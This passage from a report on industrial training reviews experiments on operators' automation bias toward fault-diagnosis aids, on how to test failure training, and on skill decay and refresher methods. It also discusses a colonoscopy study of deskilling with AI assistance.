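Seeing the aid miss faults did not make people check its diagnoses more carefully. Both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and 74 per cent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Everyone had seen at least two misses by then, so the final error rate can't be used to compare people who had seen misses with people who hadn't. It does show that seeing misses gave little protection against following a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier work, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no warning.

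People lowered their reliance only on the function that had failed, which Bahner and colleagues see as partly good news. Muir and Moray had found that distrust of one function could spread to others. But if lessons are this specific, trainees have to experience a failure of every function, which means more failures in training.

In 2016, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell tested the idea with a longer gap between training and testing. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with automatic fault repair. The automation was fully reliable for one group, sometimes made wrong diagnoses for another, and sometimes missed faults for the third. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

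People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This supports the view that what people learn is specific to the kind of failure they trained with. It also raises a concern that the Bahner experiments did not, which is that people who have seen an aid miss faults may conclude that they can trust any diagnosis it does give. If so, training for one kind of failure could make another more dangerous. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did.

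The groups began the test with different levels of trust in the automation, but the differences disappeared as the test went on. Everyone was now facing the same failures, which probably mattered more than what they had seen a week earlier.

### One failure against twenty successes

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined the combined effect of an aid's successes and failures. In this experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked 88 students, in four groups of 22, what they had seen. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. For half the students, it had also made a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

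| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed it, as their first wrong diagnosis | Followed it, as their second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an error before followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.049, so the difference would not have been significant if one more student in the second group had followed it. Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones, although the researchers had expected them to be.

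Students in the two longer sessions also rated their trust in the aid periodically. An error at the start lowered trust sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. They explain this with two feedback loops. When the aid succeeds, people trust it more and check it less, and if nothing goes wrong they learn that checking was unnecessary. When it fails, people trust it less and check it more, and this effect is stronger.

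This imbalance is what one would expect from someone weighing the evidence correctly. Suppose a student thinks the aid is equally likely to be a good one, right 98 per cent of the time, or a mediocre one, right 90 per cent of the time. A correct diagnosis is slightly more likely from the good aid, so it multiplies the odds that the aid is the good one by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. A wrong diagnosis is five times as likely from the mediocre aid, so it divides those odds by 5. It then takes 19 correct diagnoses to get back to even odds. Other assumptions would give a different ratio, so a trainer should not treat 20 to 1 as a constant.

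Students who had seen an early error kept checking more readings than the others even after their distrust had faded. They checked 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings throughout the session, against 92.0 per cent for the others, and did not take detectably longer. A trainer who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off.

These results qualify the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing an error seems to reduce the bias, but two of the 44 experienced students still followed a wrong diagnosis within about two hours of seeing one. Manzey and colleagues also note that such effects usually develop over months or years at work, while laboratory experiments have to reproduce them in hours.

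### Can training teach the wrong failure rate?

An aid that misses two faults in ten during training appears to fail 20 per cent of the time. Slides published by the National Academies use 0.1 per cent as an example of a very rare failure rate. If the aid failed that rarely in real use, a trainee who expected the same rate as in training would overestimate it by a factor of 200.

A trainee who overestimates how often an aid is wrong may check it more than is worthwhile, depending on the cost of a wrong diagnosis. If a wrong diagnosis costs 100 times as much as a check, checking is worthwhile only if the aid is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. A trainee who believes the error rate is 20 per cent will then waste time checking an aid that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If a wrong diagnosis costs 5,000 times as much as a check, every diagnosis is worth checking even at the true rate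 of 0.1 per cent.

Disuse is a more serious problem. An operator who diagnoses 85 per cent of faults correctly by hand has good reason to ignore an aid that seems to be right only 80 per cent of the time. But if the aid is actually right 98 per cent of the time, ignoring it leads to 13 more wrong diagnoses in every 100 faults.

Telling trainees the true failure rate may not be enough to correct an impression they formed through experience, since trainers adopted failure exposure when words alone seemed too weak. Training at the true rate is impractical. At ten faults an hour, about the pace of the 2010 experiment, a trainee would need an average of 100 hours to encounter one failure if the rate were one in a thousand.

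One experiment suggests that training operators with an unrealistic failure rate may not do lasting damage. Forty people trained for three hours with automation that was right either every time or half the time. They then worked with automation that was right either every time or 60 per cent of the time, and could choose among six levels of automation. Their training had no strong effect on their later performance or complacency, and people became complacent when the automation they were using was reliable. This eases the concern about disuse but weakens the case for failure training, because if later experience erases suspicion, it may also erase useful caution. The 2010 experiment found that caution lasted, but only within a single session.

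The most promising approach is to teach trainees when the aid fails rather than how often. They can practise the stuck-meter failure several times, for example, and the lesson stays correct however rarely meters stick. The trainer could keep this practice separate from ordinary simulator shifts, for instance by showing diagnoses beside the readings and asking which ones don't match. Trainees would know that the exercise deliberately contained many errors, and in the simulator shifts they could then see the aid work at close to its normal reliability. Nobody has yet compared this arrangement with mixing the failures into ordinary practice.

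Such training would also cover only the failures the trainer knows about. Aids that learn from data can go wrong in ways their designers did not foresee, and real failures seldom occur alone. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the sensor failures that triggered the aircraft's automatic trim system, MCAS, also set off many other warnings. The pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when MCAS wrongly activated. Operators who have only practised spotting a wrong diagnosis in a quiet plant may not manage it in an alarm flood, so some exercises should include both a wrong diagnosis and an alarm flood.

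### What a test of the training has to measure

A course that makes trainees more suspicious of the system's advice can prevent commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice, and still leave their trust badly calibrated. A test therefore has to count how often trainees reject correct advice as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

Suppose an aid is wrong on 2 per cent of faults, and two courses both raise the share of wrong diagnoses that operators reject from 50 to 80 per cent:

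| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct diagnoses rejected | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Wrong diagnoses followed, per 1,000 faults | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct diagnoses rejected, per 1,000 faults | 20 | 118 | 20 |

Course A has only made operators more likely to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong. For every 1,000 faults, it prevents six commission errors but causes 98 more rejections of good advice, so it is worthwhile only if a commission error does more than 16 times as much harm as a needless rejection. Course B has taught operators to distinguish good advice from bad. The two courses would look equally effective in a study that reported only commission errors.

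The test should include a kind of failure that the trainees have not met, because training for misses may leave people more exposed to wrong diagnoses. It should also use both a very reliable aid and a less reliable one. Well-trained operators would learn to check the less reliable aid more, while operators who had only become more suspicious would check both equally. The comparison group needs the same warning and the same amount of practice at diagnosing by hand, because either could otherwise explain any benefit.

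Disuse, or ignoring good advice, is much easier to detect than protection against a first failure, because each operator can judge dozens of correct diagnoses but has only one first failure. If twelve operators each judged 40 correct diagnoses, a rise in the rejection rate from 2 to 12 per cent would mean about 58 rejections out of 480 instead of 10. A plant could therefore learn from a small pilot whether its course was teaching people to ignore good advice, long before it had enough operators to show that the course protected them from bad advice.

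## Skills lost through disuse, and refresher training

An operator who learned to trace faults by hand in training may not have to do it again for years. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) defines skill decay as the inability to retrieve knowledge and skills after a period of disuse, which makes performance worse. The paper reviews 58 studies and notes that regular refresher training is compulsory in some high-risk industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping, but not in others.

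An operator may also do badly because they never had the skill. The German study *Kompetent für den Ernstfall?!* (Conein, Felkl and Blum, 2025) examined skill loss among chemical and pharmaceutical production workers. The follow-up report, *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025), attributes the problem mainly to people having less direct experience of the plant than they used to. Younger staff in highly automated plants often get no chance to build that experience, so they need initial training rather than a refresher.

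Other operators are only rusty, and recover their skill after an attempt or two. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork theorize that skills stay in long-term memory but become harder to retrieve as newer memories compete with them. If they are right, rustiness and decay differ only in how much practice it takes to recover. Even rustiness can be dangerous, because an operator may get only one attempt in an emergency.

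### The choice of baseline

Researchers measure skill decay by comparing performance at the end of training with the first attempt after a gap. Suppose a trainee starts up a simulated unit four times at the end of training and makes 250, 310, 350 and 330 litres of product. On the first attempt six months later, the trainee makes 245 litres.

| Baseline | Litres | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best attempt | 350 | 30% |
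| Last attempt | 330 | 26% |
| Average of the four | 310 | 21% |
| Pass mark | 200 | None |

An operator's best attempt is partly luck. If four attempts vary randomly around the same ability, the best is on average about one standard deviation above it. Comparing the best attempt with a single later one will therefore usually show an apparent loss of skill, even if the operator has forgotten nothing.

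Speed of relearning helps to separate lost skills from skills never learned:

saving = (attempts needed at first − attempts needed to relearn) ÷ attempts needed at first

If the trainee originally needed ten attempts to reach 330 litres and needs three after the gap, the saving is 70 per cent. Someone who had never learned the task would need about ten attempts, so their saving would be about zero.

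### Procedures, control and diagnosis

In continuous control, such as holding a tank level by hand, the operator sees the effect of each adjustment and can correct the next one, so a small loss of skill makes the level swing a little more. In a fixed procedure, completing one step often gives no clue to the next. An operator who has a 95 per cent chance of remembering each of 13 steps has only a 51 per cent chance of remembering all of them (0.95 to the power of 13). Diagnosis may depend more on understanding than on recall, because an operator who has forgotten a rule can sometimes work it out again from how the plant behaves.

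Sitterley and Berge's *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972) compared how well people retain continuous control skills and procedures. The study was for NASA, which was concerned about what astronauts would forget on long missions. Sitterley and Berge trained 45 novices to fly a simulated launch by hand and to respond to warnings with a branching emergency procedure. Five groups of five people then went without practice for one, two, three, four or six months.

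Flight control stayed acceptable for two months. Errors then grew to between 1.7 and 3.1 times their level at the end of training, depending on the measure. The emergency procedure took about five times as long after one month and 17 times as long after four months. Five practice flights restored flight control and ten practice runs largely restored the procedure, so people had kept much of what they learned.

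These figures are imprecise. Each interval's result comes from a different group of five people, so the jump between three and four months may partly reflect differences between the groups. The six-month group showed no loss on two of the four flight measures, which Sitterley and Berge attributed to people concentrating on a few instruments and neglecting the rest. Participants could also consult a diagram of the procedure during the flight, so they probably spent some of the extra time looking up steps.

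A later experiment with a task closer to plant work found much less forgetting. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people extensively to manage faults in a simulated life-support system and retested 17 of them after eight months without practice. They expected a general decline but did not find one. With complex faults, however, people concentrated more on the main task, as Hockey's model of effort predicts. The eight who did not return might have done worse, but the result still shows that some people can manage faults after that long without practice. The task and the original training probably matter too, so a plant can't set a refresher interval from the type of skill alone.

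### Practice, testing and mental rehearsal

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three kinds of refresher in three studies, each with 80 engineering students. After exclusions, 226 of the 240 remained. The students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves, waiting for tanks to fill, and switching on heaters in the right order. They also had to check the level of another tank every 50 seconds.

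Each study used a different version of the start-up:

- In the fixed version, students carried out 13 steps in order, within three minutes.
- In the conditional version, further steps followed, and a temperature reading determined which ones were right.
- In the parallel version, students carried out the 13 steps while watching another tank, and had to act when its level got too high or too low.

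All the students had two hours of training in the first week. In the second week, one group practised the start-up four times with the manual. Another took a skill test, which was a single start-up without the manual, after being told that a small town's water supply depended on it. A third rehearsed mentally by putting the steps in order, finding errors in a written sequence and labelling valves, without running the plant. The fourth group had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started up the plant without help, and the first attempt counted. These are the average amounts of purified gas they produced, in litres:

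| Refresher | Fixed | Conditional | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| Skill test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Mental rehearsal | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Effect size (partial eta squared) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The effect size is the share of variation in output that the groups account for, after adjusting for first-week output and, in the fixed version, for memory.

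Taken together, the refreshers raised output significantly in the fixed and parallel versions but not in the conditional one (p = 0.074). Practice led to higher output than the skill test only in the parallel version, and the skill test led to higher output than mental rehearsal only in the conditional one. When Frank and Kluge pooled the mistakes from all three studies, practice led to the fewest mistakes, and the skill test and mental rehearsal were about equal.

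They argue that people can learn to divide their attention only by doing it, while a test exercises recall of long sequences. This explanation fits the results, but the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the amount of practice may matter as much as the method. Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but by their own description all three refreshers took about half an hour.

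The losses were large for such a short gap. Even students who had practised a week earlier produced between 33 and 72 per cent less than in the first week. Part of this drop comes from using each student's best of four attempts as the baseline. Output is also a harsh measure, because a student who misses one step may produce no gas at all. In the fixed version, students without a refresher produced 75 per cent less gas than before, and their mistakes rose from 11 to 53 per cent of the number possible.

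Frank and Kluge had earlier run two experiments with 68 people each. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. People who rehearsed mentally or took a written test kept their knowledge but lost some of their skill. Frank and Kluge conclude that a test works better if people carry out the procedure than if they only answer questions about it.

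These results may undervalue mental rehearsal for experienced operators, because all the students were novices. According to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) summary of the review by Klostermann and colleagues, less experienced staff benefit more from practical exercises than from purely mental repetition. In the NASA study, reviewing the manual and photographs of the cockpit and taking a written test removed nearly all procedural errors after three months.

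### Remembering under stress

Operators often have to use a rarely practised procedure while anxious managers watch. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, simulated this with 76 engineering students and the fixed start-up procedure. Two weeks after training, some students gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17 while a camera recorded them and two people in white coats watched coldly. Others did similar tasks without an audience. All the students then started up the plant.

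Students who had received a refresher did better overall. Stress made students worse at checking the tank level but did not reduce their output, so a supervisor who judged the start-up by output would have missed the effect of stress. That could matter if the tank was leaking. The stressful event ended before the start-up began, however, so the experiment doesn't show how people perform while the source of stress is still present, such as a manager watching them.

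### Two refreshers in German chemical companies

Vogel and colleagues tested refresher training in industry. At Merck in Germany, 27 second-year trainee chemical technicians learned to run a reactor in virtual reality, and 24 completed the study. About three and a half weeks after the first session, one group repeated a stage with two simulated emergencies. One was an overheating container that would explode unless the trainee acted within two minutes. Both groups returned about two and a half weeks later.

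| | Refresher (11 people) | No refresher (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with the emergency | 16 s | 38 s |
| Time to complete the emergency stage | 606 s | 980 s |
| Average errors in that stage, first session | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Average errors in that stage, final session | 0.27 | 0.92 |

Trainees who had the refresher were clearly faster over the stage as a whole, but the evidence on the emergency itself is weaker. Vogel and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.036, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The groups did not differ significantly in how their errors changed (p = 0.094) or in a knowledge test. The journal article on the same work, *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), nevertheless reports that the training led to fewer errors.

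The researchers also tested the refresher group on the same stage it had repeated in the refresher. In the following stage, which the refresher left out, the group showed no significant advantage. The trainees may have learned the solution to one emergency, or become quicker with the headset, without getting better at handling emergencies in general. They were still in training, so the study provides little evidence about how to restore a skill that an experienced operator has not used for years.

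The other study took place at Covestro, a plastics manufacturer. Six months after a course on team skills, 45 people played card games and worked through an accident story in three half-hour sessions during their shifts. The sessions covered communication, feedback, human error and decisions in dangerous situations.

The researchers had planned a control group, but shift work made one impossible. For most of the questionnaires, only 17 to 28 people gave usable answers. Their reported use of the team techniques did not change significantly, and their average score on a test of safety decisions went from 2.36 to 2.35 out of 4. Scores improved significantly on one of the test's four questions.

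Vogel and colleagues take the lack of change as a sign that people kept their skills, but acknowledge that without a control group they can't tell whether those skills would otherwise have declined. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest loss or gain. The abstract of *What should I do now?* reports increases in team behaviour and awareness, but the detailed results do not support this. The study provides stronger evidence that a plant can fit half-hour refreshers into working shifts.

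### Does AI assistance erode skill?

The German findings from chemical plants concern automation in general and don't separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of having less contact with the equipment, so they don't show whether AI aids cause the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about. In the three-aid experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students diagnosed faults by hand as well after two hours with an aid as they had before, but two hours is too short to show what happens over years.

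The best-known evidence on skill loss and AI comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of these patients.

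The study compared two periods, so other changes between them could also explain the fall. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have examined them less carefully because they were busier. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

Even if the AI was responsible, disuse is not the most convincing explanation, because the doctors still got plenty of unaided practice. The date of each examination determined whether they had the AI, and nearly half of the examinations in the later period took place without it. The doctors may instead have become used to having the software point things out, and searched less actively when it was off. Researchers could test this by checking whether detection recovered after a few weeks without AI. A quick recovery would suggest a change of habit more than a lost skill.

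Searching a video image for growths is more like watching a display for a rare signal than tracing a leak through a plant. An industrial study would have to test operators before the aid was installed, test them again without it months later, and compare them with similar crews who never had it. It should also include a few practice faults after the second test to see how quickly any lost skill came back.

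### Refresher intervals and scheduled manual operation

These experiments don't support a single refresher interval for all operators. Students forgot much of a start-up procedure within two weeks of a two-hour course, while people trained extensively on another simulation showed no general decline in managing faults after eight months. An annual refresher may be too late for new operators and unnecessary for some experienced ones.

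The evidence supports a refresher shortly before planned work, such as starting up a unit after maintenance. The crew knows the date in advance, and a few practice runs restored most of the lost skill in the NASA study. It also makes sense to schedule new operators' first refresher within weeks of training, and to have them carry out the procedure instead of only reading it.

Emergencies are unpredictable, so a plant has to find out how long its own operators stay competent. It could assign them at random to an unannounced simulator test after one, three or six months, and score only the first attempt. Small groups would leave the failure rate uncertain. If all eight operators in a group passed, the true rate could still be as high as 31 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). It would take 29 passes in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below 10 per cent.

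Some plants may consider switching the automation off at set times so that operators can practise. None of these experiments tested this, and the case for it depends on which skill the plant wants to protect. Running a steady process by hand mainly exercises continuous control, the skill that lasted longest in the NASA study. It gives little practice at emergency procedures or diagnosing faults, and a mistake affects the real plant. Practising this way makes more sense for younger operators, who may never have learned how the process responds to their adjustments.

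Operators could practise diagnosis by working through recorded faults with the aid's answer hidden, then comparing their answers with the aid's. This would put no equipment at risk, and the plant could keep the results as a record of unaided skill. A plant should start these exercises before it installs an AI aid, because it can't measure operators' original skill once they have come to depend on the aid.
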